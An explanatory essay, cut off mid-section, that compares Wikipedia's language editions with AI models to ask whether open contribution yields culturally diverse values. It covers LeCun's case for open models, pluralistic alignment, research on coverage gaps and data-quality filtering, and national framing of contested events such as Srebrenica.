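# What Wikipedia's Language Editions Suggest About Cultural Diversity in AI Values

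## Why compare AI models with Wikipedia's language editions?

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia that volunteers write in more than 300 languages. Each language edition has its own articles and its own community of editors. Many people now ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on large language models, questions they would once have looked up in an encyclopedia. Chatbot makers therefore face a problem that Wikipedia's editors have had since 2001, which is how one source can serve readers in different parts of the world who disagree about religion, history, politics and family life. Some advocates of open AI think Wikipedia has already solved this problem.

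The most prominent of them is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and was chief AI scientist at Meta when he made the argument. In an interview with TIME on 26 January 2024, LeCun predicted that people would soon get nearly all of their information through AI assistants. Because languages, cultures and values vary so much, he thought it unacceptable for everyone to depend on a closed commercial system. He said a company on the American West Coast could not have produced Wikipedia: "Wikipedia is crowdsourced because it works." He argued that people all over the world would likewise have to help train AI systems, or at least fine-tune them (train them further on a smaller set of examples), and he thought they would only do this for an open platform.

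The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, also from 2024, has a longer version of the argument. LeCun argues that nobody can build an unbiased AI system, because people disagree about what counts as bias. A big company with one product for everybody will try to offend as few customers as it can, but somebody will object whichever way it leans. Democracies deal with the same problem in the press by having many newspapers. Most groups can't afford to train a large model from scratch, so LeCun wants the few organisations that can to release their models. Any government, company or group of citizens could then fine-tune a copy on its own data. He mentions a project to make Meta's Llama 2 work in all 22 official languages of India, and a startup working on the local languages of Senegal, where doctors are scarce and a model could provide medical information.

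(Meta had a stake in this conclusion. It was giving Llama 2 away at a time when Google and Microsoft held back their most powerful models.)

The analogy is imperfect because Wikipedia's contributors write the encyclopedia itself, whereas Meta built Llama 2 and outsiders then changed their own copies, which is more like taking home a finished encyclopedia and rewriting some of the entries. LeCun passes over this difference with the phrase "or at least fine-tuned", but takes it more seriously in a later proposal. In a keynote at the UN's Open Source Week, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), he called on countries and institutions to train one global model together. This is the aim of Project Tapestry, a collaboration he helped start. Each participant would keep its own data at home and share only the numbers that the model learns from that data. Local fine-tuning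 would come afterwards.

LeCun's argument combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others. The first is that if anyone can contribute, the result will reflect many cultures. Wikipedia is the evidence for this, but the claim would be weaker if most contributors came from a few places or if contributors everywhere relied on the same few sources. The second is that open models will have diverse values. Yet a model that anyone can download may have learned from the same web pages as closed models, and from people with much the same tastes. The third is that local adaptation will produce local values. But adaptation might change only the language, so that a model speaks perfect Hindi and still judges a quarrel between a father and a daughter the way a Californian would.

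Elon Musk's company xAI has since tried to do what LeCun said no company could. DW's *Wikipedia at 25* (2026) describes Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI generated with its own language model and launched in 2025 with nearly 885,000 articles. Grokipedia is a poor counterexample to LeCun's claim because some of its entries are near-verbatim copies of Wikipedia's.

### Pluralism by policy

Developers of closed models reply that a company can pursue diversity as a policy without giving its model away. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) argues that only a small number of countries can develop leading models, and that the practical question for the others is how to adapt the best one available. OpenAI was then piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia, with local curricula and teaching methods. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE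 Market* (2026), it was also working with the Abu Dhabi company G42 on a version suited to the dialect, culture and law of the United Arab Emirates. A localized version may change language or tone, but not "the substance or balance of facts", and where a country's law forces an omission, the chatbot must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why.

These limits come from the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide about the document, found that they mostly agreed with it, and made some changes where they did not. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) raises the same concern that LeCun has stated, that a few could end up controlling AI.

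Anthropic, which makes the closed model Claude, has a comparable document, *Claude's Constitution* (2026). It makes balanced treatment of controversial topics the default, though a business that builds on Claude can switch this off, for instance to give students one-sided material for debate practice. But Pourdavood points out in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* that particular groups of people write such constitutions, and that a model may take on their outlook along with their rules. Researchers can test whether it does by comparing the model's answers with those in the World Values Survey, which has collected answers to the same questions from people in some 120 countries.

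Much of the dispute is about who decides how a model answers. Under LeCun's scheme, a community that dislikes a model's answers can retrain the model, whereas under OpenAI's it can answer a survey or its government can negotiate, but the company makes the final decision. The two sides also disagree about how much of an answer should vary. OpenAI wants the balance of facts to be the same everywhere. LeCun thinks some facts are indisputable but that much of what is called balance depends on who is judging, though he too would keep a minimum of common safeguards, with local ones added to them.

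### How Wikipedia is organised

Wikipedia has tried both things at once. Almost anyone can edit it, and a written policy tells editors what to do when views conflict.

The internet entrepreneur Jimmy Wales and the philosopher Larry Sanger launched Wikipedia in January 2001. Hundreds of thousands of volunteers now work on it every month, and readers open its articles more than 15 billion times a month, according to *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (Johnson, Liou and colleagues, 2025). Most of the team work at the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts the site. Each language edition has its own community, which decides what to cover and how, so the editions are not translations of one another. Some editors start articles from machine translations, but later changes in one edition often never reach the others, and an article in Hindi may have no English counterpart.

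Wikipedia's editions are divided by language, not by country. *Considerations for Multilingual Wikipedia Research* (Johnson and Lescak, 2022) notes that the English, French and Arabic editions draw editors from many countries, while the Croatian and Japanese editions are tied much more closely to a single society. This makes the editions hard to match with research on AI and culture, which tends to compare countries. For example, there is no Nigerian Wikipedia to compare with a model's description of Nigerian opinion. Nigerians write in the English, Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo editions, and they share the English one with Americans, Britons and Indians.

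Nobody owns an article. Editors argue over changes on the article's discussion page and try to reach consensus. Each community chooses administrators from its own editors, usually by a vote or something close to one. Administrators can delete pages, lock them against editing and block accounts. Serious disputes can go to an arbitration committee, which the community also runs. The Foundation steps in directly only in rare cases, for legal or safety reasons. So the editions have come to differ in their rules as well as their contents. Unlike most editions, Portuguese Wikipedia requires an account to edit, and communities differ a good deal over which sources they consider reliable.

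Wikipedia's language editions are supposed to share the principle of a neutral point of view, or NPOV. Under the English edition's policy, editors must cover every important view that reliable sources have published, fairly and with as little "editorial bias" as they can. They must write in an impartial tone and give each view due weight, in proportion to its prominence in those sources. The belief that the Earth is flat can have its own article, for example, but it gets no weight in the article about the Earth. Editors should describe a controversy without trying to settle it or find a midpoint. They may also use biased sources that are reliable on the point at issue. A government's website is one-sided, for instance, but it is still a good guide to that government's position.

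NPOV is therefore a rule about summarising sources. If Japanese and Korean historians have published different accounts of the same war, and editors in each language rely mainly on their own historians, both editions can follow the rule and still disagree. The rule is also less universal than Johnson and Lescak suggest when they describe it as common to the language editions. Johnson and colleagues looked for counterparts to the English policy page and found them in 126 editions, fewer than half.

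Sanger, who drafted the early neutrality guidelines and left after little more than a year, doubts that openness can produce neutrality. He told DW that a project like Wikipedia could not come close to neutrality without experts who are committed to it, and that the people who get to edit are all of one type, "global, academic, secular, progressive". If he is right, 300 editions might contain fewer points of view than their number suggests.

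### How developers make a language model, and what "open" means

Values enter a language model at more than one point. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict each next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. LeCun put the usual amount of text in 2024 at about ten trillion tokens, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. After each batch of predictions, training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. The trained model assigns a probability to every possible next token. It writes by drawing a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. Views that are common in the training text therefore tend to be common in what the model writes.

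Such a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. It learns to do so in post-training, which LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss in *Learning Abstractions*. Experts write good answers for the model to learn from. People also rate several answers to the same question, and these ratings are the preference data. The developer usually uses them to train a second, smaller network to predict how highly people would rate a new answer, then adjusts the main model until it produces answers that score well. Written principles can replace some of the human ratings. Anthropic, for example, uses its constitution to produce training material and to rank possible responses.

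A model might end up with the values of the people who write web pages, the raters, and whoever drafted the principles, and these may be very different people. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) criticises the usual use of ratings because it fits the model to an average preference and treats disagreement among raters as noise, when that disagreement may be what a pluralistic system should preserve.

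In debates about AI, "open" can mean two things. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. Llama 2 is an example, and LeCun calls it open source, although Meta did not publish its training data. A fully open model also has public training data and code, so outsiders can see whose writing and ratings went into it and, with enough computing power, repeat the training with different data. A closed model stays on its developer's computers. Users can give it instructions, and sometimes pay to fine-tune it, but on terms the developer sets and can withdraw.

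All of this concerns what people may do with a model once it exists, not who took part in making it. A small team in one city can release a fully open model, and a developer that keeps its model closed can hire raters in sixty countries. Wikipedia is open in both respects, because the people who may copy the text may also write it. This makes it an attractive precedent for AI models, but also one that is easy to misapply.

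### Three senses of pluralism

Measuring "diversity of values" requires a precise definition. Sorensen and colleagues define three ways a model can be pluralistic, and *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates all three with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Here the model would explain the case for expanding broadly, for expanding with exemptions, and for leaving access as it is. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it or if a significant part of the population would agree with it.

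A steerable model answers faithfully from whatever perspective the user specifies. If a user told it to put access for people with limited mobility first, it would reason from that priority throughout, rather than politely acknowledge it in the opening sentence and then return to its usual opinion.

A distributional model gives each answer as often as a particular population does. Suppose 50% of residents want broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change (the figures are invented). Asked a hundred times, the model should give about fifty, thirty and twenty of each, though any single reply may be completely one-sided. Written out, the target is

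P_model(answer | question, group) ≈ P_people(answer | question, group)

and the choice of group matters as much as the match. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two groups of equal size, where 80% of one and 20% of the other favour some option. A model that gets the groups the wrong way round will still reproduce the overall 50–50 split perfectly, while being off by 60 percentage points on each. Put countries in place of groups, and a model could match world opinion and misrepresent every nation in it.

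Each sense has its own problems. If a model presents all the reasonable answers, somebody has to decide which ones are reasonable, and a careless choice makes fringe views look as credible as mainstream ones. Steering a model by nationality or religion can lead to caricatures. A distributional model will produce harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and it is hard to say whose distribution a general chatbot should match.

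A Wikipedia article that follows the neutrality rule is closest to an Overton answer, except that editors weigh views by their standing in published sources, not by how many people hold them. The editions together work more like steering, because a reader who switches language gets another community's account. LeCun asks for variety between systems, while Sorensen and colleagues define pluralism within one, and neither guarantees the other. A hundred national models that each gave their country's majority view would differ from one another but could leave out every minority, while a single closed model could in principle pass all three tests.

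Researchers have not studied the three senses equally. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) observes that work on cultural alignment, meaning how closely a model's answers match those of a given population, often takes the form of steering. Researchers have asked many times, for example, whether a model can answer like a typical Indonesian. In a survey of 70 works available by mid-October 2026, Wu and Bodhwani found seven that tested steering by country or region and ten that tested distributions at that level, with some papers doing both. They found none that tested Overton pluralism at that level. Researchers have hardly ever asked whether a model would show an Indonesian reader the range of views Indonesians hold.

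## How much do the language editions differ in coverage and quality?

LeCun's argument depends on the editions containing different things. If the English Wikipedia already held nearly everything in the other 300 editions, those editions would let more people read Wikipedia but would add little from their own cultures. For years, many computer scientists who used Wikipedia as data assumed something like this. Hecht and Gergle (2010), in *The Tower of Babel Meets Web 2.0*, called the assumption the global consensus hypothesis. The hypothesis is that encyclopedias in every language should cover roughly the same concepts and describe them in nearly the same way, so a gap between two editions is a fault to be repaired. For example, when two earlier researchers noticed that the English edition seemed to lack most of the topics in the German one, they concluded that something was clearly wrong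 with the links between the editions.

### Few topics appear in every edition

Hecht and Gergle first had to work out which articles in different languages were about the same thing. Editors link many articles to their counterparts in other editions, and bots (programs that edit automatically) add more links, but many are still missing. They took 25 of the largest editions as of mid-2009, with about 11 million articles in total, and treated the links as one network. If a Korean article links to an English one, and the English one links to a Slovak one, all three count as one concept, even without a direct link between the Korean and Slovak articles. The algorithm starts from any article, follows links in both directions until it finds no new articles, labels all the articles it reached as one concept, and then repeats the process from another article.

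Missing links would make the editions look more different than they are, so bilingual volunteers searched for counterparts that the algorithm had overlooked. They found counterparts for 8% of the unmatched articles they checked between Italian and English, 6% between Spanish and English, and 2% between Japanese and English. They found no false matches.

The 25 language editions overlapped very little. Over 74% of concepts had an article in only one language, and more than 95% had articles in six or fewer. Only 6,966 concepts (0.12%) appeared in all 25, including milk, the periodic table, the Turing machine, Chelsea F.C. and Britney Spears. Even with the most generous allowance for missing links, 68% of concepts appeared in only one language.

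(The 0.12% sounds more dramatic than it is. The smallest edition, Hebrew, had about 96,000 articles, while the 25 editions together covered some 5.8 million concepts, so the common core could never have exceeded 1.7%. It is more informative that only about 7% of the Hebrew articles had counterparts everywhere else.)

The result holds even without the small editions. Among English, German and French alone, 80% of concepts appeared in only one language and 7% in all three. The English edition was more than three times the size of the German one but covered only about half of the German edition's concepts. It covered at most three-quarters of the concepts in any other edition in the study.

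Many of the missing articles are about subjects that foreigners have little reason to write about. The Prinzipalmarkt, an important shopping street in Münster, had only a German article, and the Lansing Lugnuts, a minor league baseball team, had only an English one. Low overlap therefore shows that editors write about what is around them, but not that they understand the world differently.

Hecht and Gergle also compared articles on the same concept. They used the links inside each article as a rough summary of its content and calculated

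overlap = links the two articles share ÷ links in the article with fewer links

If one language's article on psychology links to 20 topics, another's links to 60, and they share 8, the overlap is 8 ÷ 20, or 0.4. The average over 217,000 pairs of articles was 0.41. Some of the difference was cultural. For example, the Spanish article on psychology had a section on Latin America's contribution to the field, which the German one lacked. Some of it came from linking habits. Both articles discussed biology, but only the Spanish one linked to it. Two people from the same town would also write different articles about psychology, and without knowing how different, it is hard to say how much of the gap is cultural.

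### Editors write most about their own part of the world

An earlier paper, *Measuring Self-Focus Bias in Community-Maintained Knowledge Repositories* (Hecht and Gergle, 2009), named self-focus bias as one cause of the gaps. This bias occurs when contributors record what seems important and correct to them and to many of their fellow contributors, but not to the contributors of similar projects, which in Wikipedia's case are the other language editions.

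To measure it, they took the articles with map coordinates in 15 editions, as these stood in autumn 2008. For each article they counted the links from other articles in the same edition, on the assumption that editors link more often to what they think matters. They then added up the links by country and calculated

self-focus ratio = links to the leading country where people widely speak the language ÷ links to the leading country where they do not

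In the English edition, places in the United States received 1,366,261 links, 7.2 times as many as places in France (189,698), the leading country outside the English-speaking world. The equivalent ratio was 6.4 in the Japanese edition, 6.3 in the German, 4.2 in the French and 2.2 in the Finnish. In the Finnish edition, Finland, with about five million people, received more than twice as many links as the United States.

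Twelve of the 15 editions had a ratio above 1. The exceptions were Dutch (0.7), Swedish (0.6) and Portuguese (0.3). In the Dutch and Swedish editions, the United States ranked first and the home country second. Hecht and Gergle thought this might be because many Dutch and Swedish people read English. In the Portuguese edition, Italy and the United States ranked above Brazil, perhaps because of a bot.

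The measure is crude because it leaves out everything that has no location and scores each language by whichever of its countries does best. The English edition's 7.2 is therefore a figure for the United States. Britain had about a third as many links, and neither India nor Nigeria was among the top seven countries, although both have many English speakers. The results can also depend on how links are counted. When Hecht and Gergle gave more weight to links from prominent articles, the Norwegian ratio fell from 1.4 to 0.5, though the Catalan one hardly changed.

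Still, the pattern is hard to explain by chance or by population, which had little to do with how many links a country received. No country in sub-Saharan Africa attracted many links in any of the 15 editions, none of which was in an African language. If editors everywhere write mostly about home, places without a large community of editors depend on outsiders, who give them less attention.

### The culture gap

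Geographic coordinates can identify articles about towns and monuments, but not articles about festivals, political parties or poets. Miquel-Ribé (2020), in *The sum of human knowledge?*, describes a broader measure he calls cultural context content, which includes all the articles in an edition about its speakers' places, people, traditions, language, politics and so on.

Miquel-Ribé and a colleague identified these articles in 40 editions. For each language, they listed the territories where people speak it, the names for those people and the name of the language. An algorithm then collected articles located in those territories and articles with one of the listed words in the title. It also collected articles from categories whose names contained those words, such as "Performing Arts in England", and from their subcategories.

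Following Wikipedia's categories can lead off topic, however. For example, "Wars involving the United States" leads to "World War II", which leads to articles about the German army. The algorithm therefore kept an article from the categories only if at least 15% of its links pointed to articles it had already accepted. It then repeated the test with the enlarged set. A human check of all 40 editions found that, on average, about 8% of the accepted articles did not belong and about 6% of the rejected ones should have been accepted.

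On average, a little under a quarter of each edition was about its own speakers' culture. The Japanese edition had the highest share, at 49%, followed by the English edition at 47%, even though people all over the world use the English edition as a reference work. By 2020, only 17% of the Catalan edition was about Catalan-speaking places and culture. Miquel-Ribé, who is Catalan, had expected a higher share because he thought Catalan editors would overcompensate for the decades when Franco's dictatorship suppressed their language.

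The next step was to ask how much of this local material reaches readers of other languages. For two editions A and B,

coverage of B by A = B's local articles that also exist in A ÷ all of B's local articles

In an invented example, three small editions have 40, 100 and 600 articles about their own cultures, and a large edition has counterparts to 10, 60 and 90 of them. The large edition covers 25%, 60% and 15% of the articles, an average of 33%. But it covers only 160 of all 740 articles, or 22%. The average is higher because it gives each small edition equal weight, regardless of size.

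The real average for English was 34%, and the median was 28%. The largest encyclopedia in the world lacked about two-thirds of what a typical other edition covered about its own culture, and it was still one of the best. In 2009, it had covered more than half of all the topics in most of the editions that Hecht and Gergle studied. The years and languages differ, but the comparison suggests that English readers are most likely to miss out on local subjects.

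In the other direction, other editions carried barely 5% of the local articles in English and German. This is partly because the English edition was so large, so the low share isn't clear evidence of indifference to the English-speaking world. English had about 2.3 million local articles, more than any other edition had in total at the time. Even if every article in the Icelandic edition had matched one of them, it would have covered fewer than 2%.

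Miquel-Ribé found that, on average, 60% of the articles that exist in only one edition concern that edition's own culture. Wikipedians told him that translation usually runs from large editions to small ones, so what a small community writes about its own region often isn't translated. This supports LeCun's first claim in one sense, because people in many places did write about their own cultures. But somebody who reads only one edition sees little of that writing, and somebody who used only one of LeCun's many AI assistants would be similarly limited.

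Hecht and Gergle call self-focus a bias. Miquel-Ribé at first wondered whether it was one, but later encouraged it. He found that readers view local articles even more than their number would suggest. He worries more about editions with too little self-focus. In 39 African editions, local culture accounted for an average of only 11% of articles. Afrikaans had 24%, similar to the figure for a European language. Miquel-Ribé attributes the low figures to the use of English or French for schooling and official business, which leaves many African languages to private life.

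### Research that English Wikipedia doesn't cite

Language editions can differ in the sources they cite as well as in their local coverage. Sources matter because the neutrality rule requires editors to summarise what reliable sources have published. Taylor (2026) examined 5.4 million research articles cited across 36 editions. About 2.3 million of them (43%) are cited only in non-English editions.

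This is good evidence that the other editions are more than partial translations of English, because an editor who had only translated would have kept the English article's references. It also suggests that even science coverage differs between editions. But a study that only the German edition cites may still be in English and come from an American university, so different citations don't necessarily reflect different perspectives. Taylor found that the larger non-English editions tended to have a higher proportion of citations that no other edition shared.

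The 2.3 million is also a total across 35 editions, far more than any one reader uses. *Closing the computational biology ‘knowledge gap’* (2024) reports that individual non-English editions covered at best barely 20% of the English edition's material on computational biology, mostly in much less detail. An organised editing competition measurably improved the Spanish articles, so at least some of the gap comes from a shortage of people working on them.

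### Why article counts mislead

Johnson and Lescak list technology, local context and the way each community governs itself among the causes of differences between editions. Bots are the clearest example of technology's effect. A bot can fill in a template sentence with a town's name and population, publish the page, and repeat this for other towns thousands of times a day.

The edition in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, has 6.1 million articles, more than twice as many as the Swedish edition. Bots wrote about 99% of them. In 2015, only about 1,200 of the edition's 1.2 million articles, or 0.1%, concerned Cebuano speakers' own culture. The edition in Guarani, an indigenous language of South America, had about 3,000 articles, of which some 700 were about its speakers' culture. The Cebuano edition was 400 times larger overall but had less than twice as many articles about its speakers'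 culture.

Article counts have misled people who use them to measure how well a language is doing online. *The method behind the unprecedented production of indicators* (2023) describes a project that ranks languages by their presence on the internet. Its early versions gave an unearned advantage to languages with a heavy presence on Wikipedia. Some editions had inflated their counts by translating articles from other editions and then hardly ever updating them. The project replaced the article count with a formula that multiplies articles by edits, editors and "depth" (a Wikimedia statistic meant to show how much collaborative work goes into an edition) and adjusts for the number of speakers. Because the formula multiplies these factors, even millions of articles add little to a language's score if hardly anybody works on them. Depth is also imperfect, since edits by bots can raise it.

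### An audit of every edition except English

AI developers often treat Wikipedia as a model of clean writing and use it to judge other web pages. In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2026) tested the quality of Wikipedia's own text. They ran all the non-English editions through filters that developers normally use on messy web text, reasoning that the filters should remove very little from a good encyclopedia.

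The script filter deleted characters from the wrong writing system, such as Latin letters in a Cherokee article. It removed 3.3% of all characters but almost no whole articles. Some of the foreign text came from bad translation. The Assamese article on Alexander Fleming, for instance, was mostly a copy of the English one.

A filter for exact duplicates then removed 1% of articles overall, but a much larger share in some editions. The Yorùbá edition lost almost 60% of its 33,819 articles, many of which consisted of a single word meaning "reference". In Dagbani, a language of northern Ghana, 48 pages about different places had identical text.

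Most of the losses came from a filter for near-duplicates. It breaks each article into small pieces of text and compares the sets:

similarity = pieces that both articles contain ÷ pieces that either article contains

If two articles have 100 pieces each and share 93, there are 107 different pieces between them, and the similarity is 93 ÷ 107, or 0.87. That is above the filter's threshold of 0.85, so the filter would remove one of the articles. If they shared only 90, the similarity would be 0.82 and both would stay. In practice the filter estimates the similarity from short numerical fingerprints, because comparing every pair among tens of millions of articles would take too long. It typically catches sets of articles like those on the regions of the Philippines in the Pangasinan-language edition, which differ only in the name, the area and the census figures.

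This filter alone removed 28% of non-English articles. The three together removed 29% of articles but only 12% of characters, since the rejected pages were mostly short. Some of the biggest editions lost the most:

| Edition | Articles before filtering | Share removed | Articles left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cebuano | 6.1 million | 80% | 1.2 million |
| Swedish | 2.6 million | 47% | 1.4 million |
| Dutch | 2.1 million | 35% | 1.4 million |
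| Vietnamese | 1.3 million | 58% | 0.5 million |

Editions with more bot-written articles tended to lose more to the near-duplicate filter (correlation 0.63), as expected if the filter was mostly removing those articles.

Tatariya and colleagues then sorted the editions into four quality levels by the share of their articles and characters that survived. Most of the languages with plenty of digital text reached the top level. Arabic was in the second, Swedish, Vietnamese, Serbian and Basque were in the third, and Cebuano was in the fourth. But the top level also included 113 editions in languages with very little digital text, about a third of all editions. An edition written by a small community can evidently be cleaner than one with many more articles.

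However, "quality" here means only what the filters can detect, which is repetition and the wrong alphabet. They cannot detect false claims, bad grammar or one-sided accounts, and they miss English text in any edition that also uses the Latin alphabet. A top-level edition could be full of errors as long as its articles didn't repeat each other. The filters can also be too harsh on repetition. Three thousand articles about villages may be nearly identical, but for somebody from one of those villages, its article may be the only thing online about it in their own language.

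### What happens when models train on the text

If the filters remove only junk, a language model trained without the removed text should do as well as one trained with it. Tatariya and colleagues tested this in three ways, each time comparing a model trained on the raw edition with one trained on the filtered edition.

The researchers first trained small models from scratch in 50 languages, one language per model, and tested how well each could sort sentences by topic. For most languages, training on the filtered text instead of the full edition changed the score by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Cebuano model improved by 12% even though the filters had removed most of its training text. As a control, the researchers also trained models on the same number of articles chosen at random. These models did clearly worse on average than the ones trained on filtered articles, especially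 for the lower-quality editions.

The exception was Acehnese, an Indonesian language with about 13,000 articles. Filtering removed more than half of them, and the model's score fell by 0.12. When there is so little text, even repetitive articles seem to help the model.

Developers more often take a model already trained on many languages and train it further on a new one. When Tatariya and colleagues did this with Meta's multilingual model XLM-R, filtering helped most of the editions below the top level. Even Acehnese gained 0.08, presumably because the model no longer had to learn everything from one small encyclopedia. On a reading comprehension test, all but one of the languages did better with the filtered text.

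The last experiment compared two multilingual models trained from scratch on the 100 largest editions, one on raw text and one on filtered text. The differences were again small. Filtering tended to help the weaker editions on reading comprehension, but nearly every language did slightly worse with it on a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

The experiments support the claim that much of the removed text was of little use for training. They don't show whether anything of cultural value was lost with it, because a model can sort sentences by topic without knowing which villages exist in Aceh. The models were also small and designed to analyse text, not write it. The researchers avoided chatbot-style models because these had almost certainly been trained on Wikipedia already. When they tried to train one from the Chinese company DeepSeek on Wikipedia text, it predicted the text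 well almost from the start.

### Errors that only a speaker would notice

Some of the worst text on Wikipedia isn't repetitive. In 2020 a Reddit user pointed out that an American teenager who didn't speak Scots had written a large share of the Scots edition. Many of the articles were English sentences with some words swapped or respelled. They stayed up for years because Scots is close to English and has no single standard spelling, and few fluent speakers were editing. The articles differed from one another and used the right alphabet, so filters like those in the audit probably wouldn't have rejected them.

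Other small editions have similar problems. Studies cited by Tatariya and colleagues found that people who apparently weren't native speakers had written much of the Yorùbá and Twi editions and left out the accent marks readers need. Speakers of several creole languages often couldn't understand sentences from their own Wikipedias.

Machine translation makes this kind of text much easier to produce. The Greenlandic edition is one example, which the journalist Jacob Judah described in MIT Technology Review in 2025. When Kenneth Wehr, a German who had studied Greenlandic, took over running the edition, he found that people who didn't speak the language had written nearly all of it. He deleted most of the articles, but people kept adding more by pasting in the output of translation programs. One article gave the population of Canada as 41. Wehr eventually asked for the edition to be closed,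 and Wikipedia's language committee agreed.

Judah's report also explains how errors in Wikipedia can lead to more errors. Developers train translation programs on whatever text they can find, and for many small languages, Wikipedia is one of the few public collections. If much of it is wrong, the program learns the mistakes, and people who can't recognise them paste its output into new articles. Developers then train the next program on those articles.

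An edition that misrepresents its language may also worsen the text that developers collect from other sites. Developers often sort web pages by language with a program trained on Wikipedia. If the program was trained on a flawed edition, it could reject pages by real speakers and accept bad imitations.

The steps of the loop are better documented than its overall effect, and it is still unclear how much worse a language's tools become each time the loop repeats. Translated nonsense reached the Greenlandic edition, and Tatariya and colleagues showed that poor text can make small models worse. But most of the differences they measured were modest, and their filters targeted clutter rather than mistranslation.

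A developer can automatically remove a million near-identical Cebuano pages and lose little. Fluent-looking mistakes are harder to remove because finding them takes a reader who knows the language, and the editions with the most of these mistakes often have the fewest such readers. Deleting the bad articles may also leave almost nothing, as it did in Greenlandic.

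## Do the language editions give the same account of contested events?

Editors in different languages write mostly about different things, but many of their articles cover the same person, battle or massacre. Those articles can disagree even when all the editors follow the neutrality rule. The value of the disagreement depends on whether the articles select different facts, judge the same facts differently, or contradict each other on a point where at least one is wrong.

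### Famous Poles and Americans

*Cultural Bias in Wikipedia Content on Famous Persons* (Callahan and Herring, 2011) compared the English and Polish articles on 15 Americans and 15 Poles as they stood in October 2008. Callahan and Herring chose well-known people from sport, politics, music, film and intellectual life, including George Washington, Britney Spears, Marie Curie and the ski jumper Adam Małysz. They coded all 60 articles for length, tone and themes, then read each pair closely to see what editors had left out.

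Callahan and Herring expected each edition to favour its own "local heroes", but the evidence was mixed. Editors gave their compatriots more detailed outlines and longer lists of achievements. Yet ten of the 15 Poles had longer articles in English than in Polish, and the most positive articles were the Polish ones about Americans. Callahan and Herring thought a general advantage for English and for Americans explained more of the results than local pride did.

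The omissions fit national interests better. The English article on Tadeusz Kościuszko, a general in the American Revolution and later in Poland, described him as a national hero of Poland, America, Belarus and Lithuania. The Polish article covered only his Polish and American connections. Polish editors also left out the Lithuanian roots of John Paul II's mother, and rebutted claims that Marie Curie had Jewish ancestry by describing her Catholic family in detail. But there were exceptions. Only the Polish article on the sprinter Irena Szewińska covered her Jewish heritage and the Communist government's antisemitic campaign of 1968.

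The English and Polish editions gave different motives for Mel Gibson's move to Australia. According to the English article, his father moved the family there hoping the Australian army would reject his eldest son for the Vietnam War. The Polish article suggested that Gibson had moved in protest against the war.

With only 15 people per country, the sample was too small for statistical tests, and it is hard to know how far the results generalise. The Polish articles on Americans averaged 958 words, against 8,249 for the English ones, so some facts may be missing only because the articles were unfinished. Judging by the grammar, Poles had also written many of the English articles about Poles, so the comparison is partly between what Poles tell each other and what they tell foreigners.

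### Srebrenica

It is harder to write neutrally about a massacre within living memory than to write a neutral biography. In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces captured the town of Srebrenica, where Dutch soldiers were serving as UN peacekeepers. Up to 8,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys died or went missing, according to the United Nations' *About the 1995 Genocide in Srebrenica*.

Rogers and Sendijarevic (2012), in *Neutral or National Point of View?*, compared several editions' articles on the Srebrenica massacre and found that the Bosnian, Dutch and Serbian ones expressed national points of view. They examined the articles' titles, contents, images, references and particular details, as well as the discussion pages and the editors' names and locations. Each of the three articles had its own editors, who used their own references. Wikipedia articles are supposed to become more neutral as editors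 argue their way to consensus, but these were already at least five years old.

In two other editions, editors with different views had to work on the same article. Editors from several countries worked on the English article, which was constantly disputed. The Serbian edition's editors often called it western. The Serbo-Croatian edition is named with the older shared term for the closely related languages of Bosnians, Croats and Serbs. Its editors tried to be apolitical and to bring the Bosnian and Serbian views together. Mixing editors kept any one country's editors from writing the English article alone, though it evidently didn't produce agreement.

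### Ingroup bias

In 2020 Aileen Oeberst and colleagues studied articles on 35 conflicts to see whether editors usually favour their own side, a tendency called ingroup bias. For each conflict they took the articles in the two sides' languages, such as the Spanish and English articles on the Falklands War. Trained raters then read translations and coded how each article presented the two groups. *Framing War Across Languages* (Xia and Gomez-Zara, 2026) summarises the study as finding that each edition's articles portrayed its own group as less immoral and less responsible for the conflict than the other group.

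The nationality of the editors also seems to affect how articles assign blame. *How article category in Wikipedia determines the heterogeneity of its editors* cites earlier research in which articles blamed the other side more when a larger proportion of their editors came from one of the countries in conflict. If so, an edition whose editors nearly all live in one country is at greater risk of this bias than one whose editors live in many.

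### Measuring 2,542 battles by their verbs

Xia and Gomez-Zara automated the comparison, which let them cover far more wars than human raters could, but limited them to measuring something narrower than blame.

They began with 788 wars since 1900 and kept the 158 in which the opposing sides had different official languages, so they could match each side to an edition. This excludes wars between countries that share a language, such as Bolivia and Paraguay. The final collection had 16,058 articles on 2,542 battles, in 20 editions.

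Software first translated every article into English. It also translated the English articles into Spanish and back, so that they would show similar traces of translation. Next, a program reduced sentences to a subject, a verb and an object, and looked up the verb in a list of more than 1,700. The list gives the subject and the object a score of +1, 0 or −1 for what the verb implies about them:

- power, meaning dominance over the other party
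- agency, meaning the ability to act deliberately and influence events
- sentiment, meaning whether the verb puts them in a good or bad light

For example, "defeated" implies that its subject has power and agency, while "survived" suggests a subject with less control. Finally, Xia and Gomez-Zara matched the people, places and military units to countries and calculated, for each article,

gap = average score of the edition's own side − average score of the enemy

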